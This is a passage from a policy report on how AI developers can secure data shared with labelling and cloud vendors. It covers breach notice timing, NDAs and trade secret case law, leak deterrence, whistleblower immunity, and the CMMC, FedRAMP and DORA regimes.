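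False alarms also do harm. Cursor temporarily shut down services "well beyond what the evidence required", which disrupted some of its features. A suspicion justifies action when the expected loss prevented is greater than the cost of acting. If replacing a set of keys costs $5,000 in staff time and leaving stolen ones active for another day would cost $100,000, replacement is worthwhile whenever the chance of theft is above 5%. This supports requiring vendors to report suspected incidents that involve keys. For a suspected leak of old test data, the developer may have nothing urgent to do, and frequent notices of this kind could distract it from serious ones.

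A developer can get both fast and accurate notice by requiring vendors to report in stages, as DORA and NIS2 do for reports to regulators. The contract might give the vendor 24 hours to name the systems and keys at risk and three days to supply logs, and require updates at fixed intervals until the vendor has identified all the affected data. OpenAI's supplier terms set only the first deadline and no schedule for updates.

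A breach notice can be both quick and useful. SecurityWeek's *AI Firm Braintrust Prompts API Key Rotation After Data Breach* reports that Braintrust, which makes software for evaluating AI systems, discovered a breach on May 4, 2026 and emailed customers the next day. The email included technical signs of the attack to look for and steps for repairing the damage. The breach involved a single cloud account, so it may have been easier to explain quickly than the two intrusions at Fireworks.

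Notice times vary widely, from one day in Braintrust's case to three days in Uber's and much longer in Notion's. These cases don't show how often vendors miss their deadlines, because most of the contracts are private and the date on which a vendor became aware of each customer's loss can be disputed. Public cases also leave out the worst outcome, in which a vendor never detects the breach or decides not to disclose it.

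## Confidentiality agreements and trade secret law

Data protection law usually doesn't cover marking instructions, so a developer whose instructions leak has to rely on its NDA with the vendor and on trade secret law. Trade secret law lets the owner of certain confidential business information sue people who take or misuse it.

A vendor NDA may deter the people it binds from disclosing what they see. It also helps the developer prove that it took reasonable measures to keep the information secret, which is required for the information to be a trade secret. A measure can serve one of these purposes without serving the other. For example, a freelancer might ignore an agreement that would satisfy a judge, and a stern verbal warning might keep a worker quiet but leave the developer with little evidence in court.

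### What counts as a trade secret

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets trade secret owners sue in US federal courts. The United States Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021) defines a trade secret as almost any business or technical information, in any form, that passes certain tests. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2016/943* (2016) sets similar tests for the EU.

| | United States | European Union |
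|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Others who could profit from the information don't generally know it and can't readily find it out by proper means | People who normally deal with that kind of information don't generally know it and don't have ready access to it |
| Value | It has independent economic value, actual or potential, because of that secrecy | It has commercial value because it is secret |
| Protection | The owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret | The person lawfully in control of it has taken reasonable steps, under the circumstances, to keep it secret |

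Under both tests, secrecy depends on what people in the trade know. A scoring method that every labelling firm already knows would fail both, even if nobody outside the industry had heard of it. Until 2016, the US test referred to "the public" rather than people in the trade.

Neither the US Defend Trade Secrets Act (DTSA) nor the EU directive lists which measures count as reasonable protection for a trade secret. Winston & Strawn, a law firm, notes this gap in the EU directive and advises that a company will have to show it actively identified and protected its secrets. A defendant can always name something more that the owner could have done. In the US, however, IPWatchdog's *Definition of a 'Trade Secret' Under the DTSA* (2016) explains that the measures need not be "heroic" or "fail-safe" but should match the value of the secret.

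The owner must also prove misappropriation. The US definition includes acquiring a secret while knowing, or having reason to know, that someone obtained it improperly, and disclosing or using a secret in breach of a duty of secrecy. Reverse engineering and independent discovery are lawful. If a rival worked out a developer's marking criteria by studying the released model's answers, the developer would have no trade secret claim, though the rival might have broken the model's terms of use.

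### Four court decisions

Four decisions by US federal appeals courts show how judges treat NDAs and the security around them.

Turret Labs made software for scheduling air cargo and licensed it to Lufthansa's cargo business, which decided who could log in. In *Turret Labs v. CargoSprint* (2022), Turret Labs alleged that CargoSprint posed as a freight forwarder to gain access and copied the software. Its complaint described security measures such as passwords and servers in monitored cages, but did not allege that Lufthansa or any user had a duty to keep the software confidential, or that Lufthansa had to limit access to people with such a duty. The Second Circuit upheld the dismissal of the case, calling the secured servers "largely irrelevant" when Lufthansa could simply let someone in. A labelling vendor that chooses which freelancers see a developer's tasks is in much the same position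 as Lufthansa.

Convolve developed a way to make disk drives quieter and shared it with the drive maker Seagate under an NDA. The agreement required Convolve to confirm in writing, within 20 days, that anything it disclosed orally or visually was confidential. The companies did this for a meeting in October 1998, but Convolve sent no confirmation after presentations in February and April 1999. In *Convolve v. Compaq* (2013), the Federal Circuit ruled against Convolve on seven of its claimed secrets, at least partly for this reason.

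Convolve pointed out that a Seagate employee had believed all the disclosures were confidential. The Federal Circuit replied that one side's private belief could not change the contract, and that the letter about the October meeting suggested both companies knew the rule. Convolve also argued that Seagate had an implied duty of secrecy despite the NDA. The court held that a written NDA replaces any implied duty on the same subject. An NDA with an impractical procedure can therefore leave the owner of a trade secret worse off than having no NDA, at least where the circumstances would otherwise have implied a duty.

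nClosures, which designed metal cases for tablets, relied almost entirely on an NDA to protect its designs. It signed the NDA with the manufacturer Block at a trade show in 2011 and then handed over its design files. By March 2012, Block had developed a competing case. In *nClosures Inc. v. Block & Co., Inc.* (2014), the Seventh Circuit found that nClosures had not marked its drawings as confidential, locked them up or kept them on a computer with limited access. nClosures had also not required NDAs from its own designer or from earlier manufacturers, despite a stated policy of doing so. It lost its appeal, even though the claim was for breach of contract rather than trade secret theft, because Illinois law enforces a confidentiality agreement only if the owner made reasonable efforts to protect the information.

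The Seventh Circuit compared nClosures with companies in two of its earlier cases. One company lost after sending an unmarked memo to 600 or 700 people, only some of whom had signed anything. The other had kept its drawings in a vault, marked each one, and required both engineers and vendors to sign agreements. Those precautions were enough to keep a judge from ending its case without a trial.

InteliClear licensed a database for tracking securities trades to ETC under an NDA, and ETC later built its own system. Investigators hired by InteliClear found "abundant evidence" that parts of the two systems were identical. In *Inteliclear, LLC v. Etc Global Holdings* (2020), the Ninth Circuit held that InteliClear had taken reasonable measures by encrypting and compiling its code (turning it into a form that people can't easily read) and by binding its licensees to confidentiality. The ruling didn't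 decide the case but allowed it to go to a jury.

InteliClear also had to identify its secrets. A description such as "our unique design and concepts" would have been too vague, and its claim survived because its general manager specified particular tables, columns and codes. A developer would likewise have to identify something specific, such as a scoring rule, rather than its "training methods" in general. The drawback is that a rival can learn from a precise claim which parts matter.

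### The rule the decisions support

An owner that shares a trade secret should bind everyone who can see it to confidentiality, follow the procedures in its own agreements, and restrict access to guard against the ways the secret could actually leak. An NDA is usually necessary when outsiders are involved, but it may not be enough on its own.

The rule is only a guide, because *Turret Labs* and *Convolve* do not bind later courts and *nClosures* depended on Illinois contract law. The cases also ended at different stages. CargoSprint won before anyone had to prove the facts, and InteliClear won only the right to continue its case. But none of the courts required perfect secrecy, and all four considered what the owner did with an agreement, not just whether one existed.

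### Instructions behind an open link

Suppose a developer sends its marking instructions to a vendor under an NDA. The vendor puts them in an online document that anyone with the link can open, and sends the link to 5,000 freelancers. A rival gets the link and uses the instructions, and the developer sues the rival.

*Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* (Ticong, 2025) reports that the labelling firm Scale AI left confidential training material for its customers Meta, Google and xAI in publicly accessible Google Docs, some of which strangers could edit. Business Insider found the problem by reviewing dozens of the files.

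The rival in the example would argue that the instructions were never a trade secret because the developer had not taken reasonable measures.

| What the rival could point to | Closest decision | What would have answered it |
|---|---|---|
| People who had signed nothing could open the document | *Turret Labs* | Named accounts, available only to freelancers who have accepted confidentiality terms |
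| The NDA covered only material marked "confidential", and the instructions had no mark | *Convolve* | A mark that the system adds to every page, or an NDA that covers all project material |
| The developer had a policy on sharing documents but never enforced it | *nClosures* | Records of access reviews and of problems the developer made the vendor fix |

The developer could reply that the legal test is what the owner did, and that the vendor broke its contract by opening the link. This is reasonable, and *Turret Labs* does not rule it out, because the plaintiff there had not alleged that Lufthansa owed a duty of confidentiality. The argument would be much less convincing if the developer's own staff had been editing the instructions through the same open link.

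Vendor assessments can therefore also serve as evidence in court. A developer could use the records to show that it asked who could open its task documents, read the answer and made the vendor close the links. Asking and then ignoring a bad answer might be worse than not asking, because the records would show that the developer knew about the problem.

Even with good measures, the claim might fail if the link spread so widely that people across the labelling trade read the instructions, because the rival could then argue that the instructions were generally known. An NDA also can't protect what is already public. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker, the Federal Circuit reversed an $18.3 million award in a medical implant case because patents had already disclosed ideas that the inventor shared under an NDA.

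### Whom an NDA deters

Deterrence requires a person who knows about the duty, expects a leak to be traced and has something to lose. If q is the chance of being caught and punished, L the resulting loss and G the gain from leaking, a person who weighs only money will keep the secret when

q × L > G.

The invented figures below show how much this can differ between three people who could each get $5,000 for a copy of the marking instructions.

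| Person | Knows the duty? | Chance of punishment | Loss if punished | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salaried engineer at the vendor | Yes, from signing the NDA and from training | 20% | $300,000 in pay and prospects | $60,000 |
| Anonymous freelancer abroad | Perhaps, after clicking through the terms | 2% | $3,000 in future work | $60 |
| Outside attacker | Has no duty under the NDA | None under the NDA | None under the NDA | $0 |

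The engineer has good reason to refuse the $5,000, mostly because leaking would mean losing the job. That would happen with or without an NDA, so the agreement deters the engineer only through the extra fear it adds. For the freelancer, the $5,000 is more than 80 times the expected loss.

Many freelancers now have more to lose than this one. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) describes recruiters advertising that rate for civil rights attorneys. At ten hours a week for 50 weeks, the work would pay $200,000 a year, and a lawyer could also risk losing a professional licence. But if the penalty is a year of that income and the chance of punishment is 2%, the expected loss is only $4,000, still less than the offer. Raising the chance of detection therefore matters as much as raising the penalty.

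OpenAI requires vendors to verify workers' identities and to have them sign a confidentiality agreement or accept equivalent duties before they start work. The identity check probably deters leaks more than the signature does, because a threat to sue means little to someone using a false name.

A developer can also make leaks traceable by giving each freelancer a slightly different version of the instructions. Two interchangeable wordings in each of 13 places produce 8,192 versions (2¹³), enough for 5,000 freelancers, so a leaked copy can be traced to one account. The method fails if the leaker summarizes the instructions instead of copying them, or if two freelancers compare their copies and remove the differences.

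An NDA does not deter outside attackers such as the intruder at Mercor, because they never signed one, but criminal law still applies to them. The United States Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* sets a maximum of 10 years in prison for stealing trade secrets and 15 years if the thief means to benefit a foreign government. The same definition of a trade secret applies in criminal cases, so an NDA with the vendor's staff could help to convict an outside attacker.

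Deterrence also does little to prevent carelessness. A freelancer who pastes a task into a chatbot to finish sooner may not think of this as disclosure. A short warning on the task page is more likely to prevent this than a clause the freelancer accepted months ago.

The risk of a leak also grows with the number of people who see the instructions. If each of 5,000 freelancers independently has a 0.1% chance of leaking them in a year, the chance of at least one leak is over 99% (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰). An NDA that halved each person's chance would lower it only to 92%. Showing the full instructions to only 200 people would lower it to 18%, even if the NDA deterred nobody.

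### Evidence from people who talked

Lawsuits and news reports offer some evidence about behaviour, nearly all of it about failures. In Law360's *App Says Ex-Engineer Stole Secrets, Used AI To Plan Move*, the hospitality company Dorsia alleges that a senior engineer planned a move to a rival using Anthropic's Claude, on an account Dorsia paid for. Claude reportedly warned that the engineer would be "toast" for taking confidential information. If the allegation is true, a salaried engineer who knew the duty of confidentiality and had a lot to lose leaked anyway, perhaps because detection seemed unlikely.

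Four contract workers who reviewed conversations with Meta's chatbots also told Business Insider that they saw users' real names, phone numbers and email addresses (Smith, 2025). They had found the work through two labelling platforms, Alignerr and Outlier. Any confidentiality agreements they may have signed, like the ones OpenAI requires, did not stop them from speaking to the press.

Cases like these can't show how often NDAs work, because a secret that someone decides to keep produces no lawsuit or article. A labelling vendor could run a proper test by showing a random half of its freelancers a plain reminder of their duty of confidentiality before each task, giving everyone a traceable version of a harmless document, and counting how many copies surfaced in each group. If 1% normally leaked the document and the reminder halved that, the vendor would need about 4,700 freelancers in each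 group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which is feasible for a large labelling firm but few other employers.

### What a court can still do after a leak

A court can issue an injunction ordering a person to stop using or disclosing a secret, but the order can't make a rival's engineers forget what they have read. It also binds only people within the court's jurisdiction, which may exclude a freelancer in another country.

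The damages a developer can collect depend on the defendant's wealth. A developer that lost $500 million and won everything owned by a freelancer with $10,000 would recover 0.002% of its loss. The vendor has more money, but a liability cap may limit what it owes. Often, only the rival that used the secret can pay for a loss of that size.

A developer that acts quickly after a leak can have a stronger claim against a rival. Under the US definition, a company that learns a trade secret by accident or mistake misappropriates it by using it after finding out that the information is a trade secret, as long as the company found out before materially changing its position. Suppose a rival's engineer comes across the open link and the developer sends a warning letter the next day. The rival would then know that the instructions are a trade secret, and using them after that could be unlawful. If the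 letter came only after the rival had spent months building a training programme on the instructions, the rival might have a defence. This is another reason for a developer to want quick notice from vendors, even when a leak involves no personal data.

The EU directive can also apply to people who never signed a confidentiality agreement. It prohibits acquiring a trade secret through unauthorized access to, or copying of, files that contain it, or through other conduct "contrary to honest commercial practices".

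### Suits over AI secrets

AI companies increasingly use trade secret law against each other. Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* reports that lawyers consider these suits a powerful tool because competition for engineers is fierce and other intellectual property protection is weak. The defendants are usually competitors and former employees, not vendors.

In one suit, a Hawaii software company accuses its chief technology officer of working with independent contractors to take its AI tool, according to Law360's *Software Co. Sues CTO Over Alleged AI Trade Secret Use*. If the contractors helped build the tool, the company may have to show what confidentiality terms they accepted, which nClosures could not do for its designer.

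xAI's suit against OpenAI shows how hard it would be for a developer to pursue a rival over a leak at a shared vendor. xAI accused OpenAI of obtaining xAI's secrets through people who had left the company. Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* reports that a federal judge dismissed the case without letting xAI try again, because xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used the information. A developer whose instructions leaked from a labelling firm would face the same requirement. It could show that the rival used the same firm and that the rival's model had improved, but neither fact would show that the rival knew it had someone else's secrets.

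Apple is trying to meet that requirement by alleging a pattern. Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets* reports its allegation that at least 11 more former employees kept or used its information when they moved to OpenAI. Apple calls this "misappropriation at the organizational level". A large employer has records of its own staff's devices and downloads, but a developer usually has none for a vendor's freelancers unless its contract requires them.

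### Reporting wrongdoing

US law protects some disclosures even if an NDA forbids them. Under 18 U.S.C. § 1833(b), nobody is liable under trade secret law for disclosing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. People may also disclose a secret in a court filing made under seal. The immunity does not excuse breaking into a system to get the information, and it does not expressly cover a claim for breach of contract.

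Employers must include notice of this immunity in any contract that governs confidential information, or have the contract refer to a policy document that explains how to report suspected violations. The statute counts individual contractors and consultants as employees, so a labelling vendor's agreements with its freelancers need the notice. An employer that leaves it out can't recover attorney's fees or exemplary damages (extra damages meant to punish) from that worker under the statute, though National Law Review points out that both might still be available under state law.

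That penalty gives a vendor very little reason to comply, because extra damages are worth almost nothing if a freelancer couldn't pay ordinary ones. It is also unclear what a developer would lose by suing a vendor's freelancer directly if the vendor had omitted the notice. The confidentiality clause in OpenAI's supplier terms does not mention the notice, so vendors have to know to add it. A developer could resolve this by supplying the wording and requiring vendors to use it.

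Critics object that broad NDAs silence workers whose disclosures may matter to users. Chatbot users, for example, had an interest in knowing that strangers could read their phone numbers, and they found out because reviewers talked to a journalist. Section 1833(b) does not protect disclosures to journalists, and it covers only suspected violations of law. A freelancer may not know whether a disturbing practice is illegal. The EU exception looks wider. XpertHR's *Trade Secrets Directive implemented* summarizes it as excluding whistleblowers from liability where disclosure serves the public interest. That could include some disclosures to the press, but a worker would have to guess how a court would judge the public interest.

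Developers can argue that a freelancer who discloses information in what they believe is the public interest might expose a method that took years to develop, whereas a regulator can investigate the method without publishing it. This is a fair reason to keep marking instructions secret, but it does not justify an NDA that covers everything a worker sees, including pay, working conditions and the mishandling of users' data, little of which would give a rival any advantage.

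Developers have a practical reason to write NDAs broadly, since *Convolve* shows the danger of protecting only what somebody remembers to mark. An NDA can cover all project material automatically without restricting workers too much if it also lists what they may always discuss and whom they may always tell. The list should be in the freelancers' own languages and name a regulator they can contact. Workers who know of a safe way to report a problem have less reason to take the documents to a journalist.

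## Government regimes: CMMC, FedRAMP and DORA

Governments, like AI developers, give sensitive data to companies whose security they cannot see, and for years they mostly relied on those companies' own claims about it. But governments can also pass laws, inspect companies and fine them. CMMC assesses the security of US defence contractors, FedRAMP approves cloud services for US government agencies, and DORA governs how financial firms in the EU use technology vendors.

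### CMMC's levels and scores

About 200,000 companies supply the Department of Defense, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by GAO, which audits for the US Congress. Many hold controlled unclassified information (CUI), which is not secret but still needs protection under law or government policy. *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, explains that contractors with CUI have had to follow the NIST SP 800-171 standard since 2017. Its 110 requirements cover areas such as staff training, two-factor sign-in and risk monitoring. For eight years the department mostly relied on contractors to report whether they complied.

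The department set up the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in 2020 to check those reports. The level a contractor needs depends on the information it handles.

| Level | Information | Requirements | Who assesses, under the original plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary contract information not meant for the public | 15 | The contractor, every year |
| 2 | CUI | 110 | An accredited private firm every three years if the CUI is defence-related, otherwise the contractor |
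| 3 | Critical CUI that needs protection from the most capable attackers | The same 110, plus 24 more | The department's own assessors, every three years |

At every level, the contractor must also affirm each year that it still complies. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Recapping CMMC Level 2* (2025), the department expected about 37% of its suppliers to need Level 2, and almost all of those to need an outside assessment.

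At CMMC Level 2, a contractor starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for each requirement it does not meet, so the lowest possible score is −203. With at least 88 points (80%), it can get conditional status. It then has 180 days to close the remaining gaps, according to the Department of War (also called the Department of Defense). Greenberg Traurig's *Recapping CMMC Level 3* (2025) gives the same 80% minimum for Level 3, the top level.

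Under CMMC, a contractor can put off only one-point requirements until after the assessment, with a narrow exception for encryption. A contractor that misses a single five-point requirement therefore fails, even with 105 points out of 110. Simple questionnaire totals lack this safeguard, so a vendor that encrypts nothing can score 99%.

### What happened when someone checked the scores

A 2019 review by the department's inspector general found that contractors did not consistently protect CUI as required. In 2022 the inspector general examined ten research contractors and, according to CSIS, found all ten in violation of the NIST standard. If the ten were a random sample, this would suggest that most such contractors were failing, since even a 74% failure rate would produce ten out of ten only 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰). But auditors may choose contractors they already suspect, and a contractor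 can violate the standard by missing one of its 110 requirements.

Two legal settlements show how far a reported score can be from the truth. MORSE Corp, a Massachusetts contractor, reported a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022, a consultant it had hired calculated the score as −142, a difference of more than three-quarters of the scale. MORSE did not correct its score until June 2023, three months after it received a government subpoena, and later paid $4.6 million to settle. Georgia Tech's research corporation paid $875,000 to settle allegations that included a claim that a score of 98 was reported for a computing environment that did not match any system holding the defence data. A clean SOC 2 report can mislead in the same way, deliberately or not, if it covers the wrong system.

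The government brought both cases under the False Claims Act, which lets it recover three times its losses, plus a penalty for each false claim. *Update on the CMMC Pause*, by Hive Systems, which sells CMMC services, notes that a false statement creates liability even if no breach happens. The act also lets a private person sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money, usually 15% to 30%. The whistleblower in the MORSE case received $851,000.

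That reward may matter more than the size of the fines. If inspections catch only 4% of violators a year, the penalty must exceed 25 times what the vendor saves to deter violations. An independent 20% chance that an insider reports the violation raises the chance of being caught to about 23% (1 − 0.96 × 0.8), which lowers the required penalty to slightly more than four times the saving.

Settlements cannot show how many contractors exaggerate, because each case began with someone who knew and reported it. However, Poireault (2026), in *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate*, reports that contractors doubted their self-assessed scores even as those scores reached a record high. Kovacs (2026), in *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind*, describes two industry surveys with a similar pattern. Kiteworks and CyberSheath, which published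 the surveys, sell compliance products and services, so they benefit when contractors worry.

### Why the Pentagon paused outside assessments

The first phase of CMMC, which began on November 10, 2025, let contractors assess themselves. Outside assessments were due to start a year later. On July 13, the Department of War's announcement *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) suspended them and ordered a 60-day review. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Years in the Making, Suspended in a Day* (2026) explains that officials also had to remove outside-assessment requirements from open solicitations and existing contracts. Contractors still have to meet the 110 requirements, assess themselves and accept occasional government checks.

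The department gave cost as a main reason, especially for small companies. It had estimated that a first outside assessment at Level 2 would cost a small company about $102,000, including $31,000 for the assessment firm. The Small Business Administration put the total cost of compliance as high as $593,800. It estimated $388,600, almost two-thirds as much, for companies that assess themselves. The $31,000 assessment fee would be only about 5% of the higher total.

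Most of the expense therefore seems to come from the security measures themselves, which contractors have been required to implement since 2017. CSIS makes the same point about critics who confuse the cost of these measures with the cost of proving compliance. The pause spares contractors the cost of proving compliance, but it should not lower the cost of complying unless they respond by doing less to meet the requirements.

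The shortage of assessors was a better reason to delay. ExecutiveGov puts the number of contractors needing Level 2 certification at about 80,000. Each needs an assessment every three years, or about 26,700 assessments a year in total. In December 2025 there were 92 authorized assessment firms and 633 certified assessors, of whom 290 could lead an assessment. If every assessment needed one lead assessor, each lead assessor would have had to finish one roughly every three working days. GAO warned that the department had not worked out what to do if capacity fell short, and that frequent waivers could defeat the purpose of the program.

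Authorizing more firms in a rush would also have been risky. *DoD audit flags weaknesses in cybersecurity certification vetting, heightening compliance risks* describes a department audit that found gaps in the process for authorizing assessment firms. The Delve allegations suggest what can happen when demand for quick certificates exceeds anyone's ability to check the auditors.

SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that the department received more than 1,100 responses to its request for comments, and that over half supported the pause. Many came from companies that would have had to pay. The Cyber AB, which accredits the assessment firms and so has the opposite interest, replied that there is "absolutely no substitute for third-party verification" and that self-assessment had already failed. The department's chief information officer, Kirsten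 Davies, told DefenseScoop that how to prove contractors' compliance was something "we need to resolve for".

PreVeil's *CMMC Reform RFI Proposal* suggests a compromise in which small contractors would start with the 56 requirements worth three or five points, upload specified evidence, and have a named executive sign a statement precise enough to carry legal consequences if false. Assessors, some of them AI systems accredited by the department, would verify the evidence later. PreVeil sells software to these contractors, but its proposal addresses a real weakness of self-assessment, since a score submitted without evidence can't be checked.

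Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that the review team outlined short- and medium-term steps. Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause* says the steps included clearer guidance for assessors, better marking of controlled unclassified information (CUI), credit for work done under other security standards and perhaps a narrower restart of outside assessments. None had official approval by the end of October.

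Some contractors have kept working on CMMC during the pause. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports a survey in which most respondents either had Level 2 certification or were still working towards it. The survey came from Redspin, an assessment firm, so its respondents may be keener on certification than the average contractor. Some contractors may also expect their customers to keep asking for certification. The pause may make a false self-assessment riskier. Ramish and Prince (2026), in *DOD's Cyber Certification Pause May Heighten FCA Risks*, argue that prosecutors will look harder at contractors' own statements when no outside assessor has verified them.

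### FedRAMP's shared approvals

Before a US agency puts its data on a cloud service, an official has to accept the risk in writing. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) began in 2011 so that agencies wanting the same service could share one assessment instead of each doing their own. Congress wrote the program into law in 2022.

On the traditional route, the provider finds an agency willing to sponsor it and prepares a description of its security. The number of required security controls depends on how much harm a breach could do: 156 for low-impact systems, 323 for moderate and 410 for high. An accredited independent assessor, paid by the provider, tests the controls. The sponsoring agency then decides whether to authorize the service, and FedRAMP reviews the evidence and adds the service to a public list. By law, other agencies must presume that the assessment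 is adequate, though each still decides for itself whether to accept the risk.

After approval, the provider enters continuous monitoring. It scans its systems every month, reports the flaws it has not yet fixed and has an assessor return each year. It normally has 30 days to fix a high-risk flaw, 90 for a moderate one and 180 for a low one. An agency should be able to see within a month or two that a vendor has stopped patching, while a customer relying on a SOC 2 report might wait a year to find out.

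Critics have long complained about FedRAMP's cost and delays. A small provider could spend a year or more on the process, or never start because no agency would sponsor it. The delays also give agencies a reason to bypass the program. When GAO surveyed 24 agencies in 2019, 15 said they did not always use FedRAMP for the cloud services they authorized, and one was using 90 services that had not gone through it. The federal government had trouble getting its own agencies to comply even with a legal mandate, much like the university whose staff bought cloud applications without telling the security team.

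FedRAMP responded in March 2025 with a faster route called 20x. Providers show that they meet a shorter set of "key security indicators", and they can begin without a sponsor. Where possible, they submit automatically collected evidence instead of hundreds of pages of description. In August 2025 the program gave priority to AI services that federal staff could use as general-purpose chatbots. By its own count, FedRAMP approved more than twice as many services in the 2025 fiscal year as in the year before.

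More approvals are an improvement only if reviewers still catch the important problems. FedRAMP holds that fresh, machine-readable evidence is more useful than a long document that goes out of date, and that agencies remain responsible for their own risks. This is convincing for anything a machine can test, such as whether storage is encrypted or administrators use multi-factor authentication, but less convincing for questions about people. ProPublica reported in July 2025 that Microsoft had used engineers in China to help maintain Defense Department cloud systems, supervised by US "escorts" who often lacked the skill to judge the engineers' work. Microsoft then ended the practice for those systems. An automated check of the software would not have revealed it, and the biggest risks at a labelling firm also involve people.

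### DORA's contracts, registers and supervisors

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms in the EU since January 17, 2025. It makes these firms responsible for the vendors they choose and gives supervisors direct powers over the most important vendors. Unlike CMMC and FedRAMP, it does not certify vendors.

Article 30 of DORA lists terms that every contract for technology services must contain. They include the locations where the vendor will process data, the customer's right to get its data back if the vendor goes bankrupt, and help during an incident at no extra cost or at a price agreed beforehand. Contracts that support critical or important functions need more terms, including unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit. A large cloud company cannot lawfully serve a bank without these terms, so the bank doesn't have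 to rely on bargaining power to get them.

For the same functions, Article 28 requires the firm to have an exit plan and to test and review it. The contract must give the firm a transition period during which the vendor keeps providing the service. An AI developer that wanted to leave a cloud provider would also need somewhere else to run its systems and enough time to move them.

Each firm must also keep a register of all its technology contracts, showing which functions they support and which subcontractors are involved in supporting important functions. Supervisors combine the registers to see which vendors the whole industry depends on. In a 2024 trial run, only 6.5% of nearly 1,000 registers passed all 116 data-quality checks, although half of the rest failed fewer than five.

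The EU's three financial supervisory authorities used the registers to choose which providers to supervise directly. In November 2025 they designated 19 as critical, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle, IBM and SAP. Several of these also host AI developers' data, but the supervisors' job is to protect European finance. They might examine how a cloud company separates its customers or recovers from a failure, which would also help AI developers, but they have no mandate to check whether somebody could steal a developer's model weights.

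A designated provider pays fees to cover the cost of its supervision. If it refuses to supply information, admit inspectors or report on the fixes it has made, the supervisor can fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover per day for up to six months. For a company with €36.5 billion in yearly turnover, the maximum would be €1 million a day, or about €180 million over six months.

These fines do not apply to a provider that cooperates but declines to follow a recommendation. The provider has to explain why, and supervisors can make the refusal public. As a last resort, national authorities can order banks to suspend or end their use of the service. They would be reluctant to do that because much of the banking system relies on the provider, which is also why it was designated.

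### The three regimes side by side

| | CMMC | FedRAMP | DORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | Contractors themselves during the pause, with some government checks | An accredited assessor, an agency and FedRAMP staff | Financial firms check vendors; EU supervisors also check critical ones |
| Who pays | The contractor, which may recover some of it through its prices | The cloud provider | The financial firm, plus fees from critical providers |
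| What happens on failure | No contract; possible False Claims Act suit if the contractor lied | No approval, or loss of it | National penalties for the firm; daily fines or, at worst, loss of customers for a critical provider |
| How small vendors cope | Some leave defence work; a few states offer grants | 20x removes the need for a sponsor | They avoid direct supervision but must accept the mandatory terms |

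CMMC is hardest on small companies because the required level depends on how sensitive the data is, regardless of firm size. CSIS reports that large contractors have made this worse by demanding Level 2 from small subcontractors whose work involves no CUI, in case it later does. CSIS suggests ten-year government loans, with repayment built into contract prices. The loans would help with cash flow, but a company seeking its first contract would still be borrowing for work it might not win.

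### What a developer could adopt alone

An AI developer can sort its vendors into levels without anyone's permission. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research organization RAND, proposed five security levels for AI developers, based on how capable an attacker each level should stop. A developer could apply the same idea to its vendors and set each vendor's level by what that vendor can access.

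Security levels work only if people know which level applies to which data. SC Media reports that defence contractors complained about inconsistent marking of controlled unclassified information (CUI), and a developer that labels everything "highly confidential" would cause the same confusion. The developer should also avoid demanding the highest level from every vendor as a precaution, as large contractors tend to do. Making that demand takes little effort, but it drives away small specialist testing firms that may not need to hold the data at all.

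The developer could also easily adopt CMMC's scoring rule. It could give each requirement a weight and choose a few that a vendor must meet before work starts, such as separate workspaces for each client and named accounts for every freelancer. Vendors could have up to 180 days to fix lesser gaps. The developer would need its own list of requirements, because NIST SP 800-171 focuses on protecting documents on a contractor's systems and barely covers risks such as a freelancer photographing a screen at home.

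PreVeil's proposal for evidence-backed self-assessment especially suits a private buyer. A labelling firm could upload its access logs, list of subcontractors and a diagram of where the data goes, and a named executive could sign for them. The developer could also copy the part of the False Claims Act that does not depend on the state, by promising a reward to any vendor employee who reports a false statement. The contract would have to forbid the vendor from punishing employees for such reports, and the developer would have to expect some false reports.

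FedRAMP's monitoring is worth copying because AI vendors change so fast. If there is a 5% chance each month that a vendor changes something important enough to make its last assessment misleading, the assessment has a 54% chance (0.95¹²) of still being accurate after a year, and a 16% chance after CMMC's three years. Davies similarly criticized CMMC for focusing too much on a single point in time. A developer could ask high-risk vendors for monthly scan results and notice of any major change, such as a new annotation platform, and limit full assessments to the vendors where something had changed.

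A developer could take the register and the exit plan from DORA. With a register that listed each vendor's data, keys and main subcontractors, Mercor's customers would have known within minutes what was at risk. The EU's trial run suggests that the first version will be full of errors, so a developer should test the register with a drill before needing it. Exit plans are realistic for labelling and support, where other vendors exist. A plan for computing power might only cover moving the most sensitive work, since no rival provider could take all of it.

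### What developers would have to do together

AI developers as a group have nearly as much leverage over their vendors as the Pentagon has over its own, though a single developer has much less. Mercor depends on AI developers for nearly all its revenue, so it could hardly refuse an assessment that all its main customers required. Even a $102,000 assessment would cost it about 0.02% of its revenue for the first half of 2026. For a specialist testing firm with annual revenue of $2 million, the same assessment would take about 5% of that revenue, so its customers might have to share the cost.

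Acting together would also give developers FedRAMP's main benefit, one assessment that many buyers can use. Carmakers have shown that private companies can do this without a government. Under their scheme, TISAX, a supplier is assessed once against the German car industry's catalogue of security requirements and shares the result with the manufacturers it chooses. The supplier pays an approved auditor to do the assessment. Developers could improve on this by jointly choosing and paying the auditor themselves.

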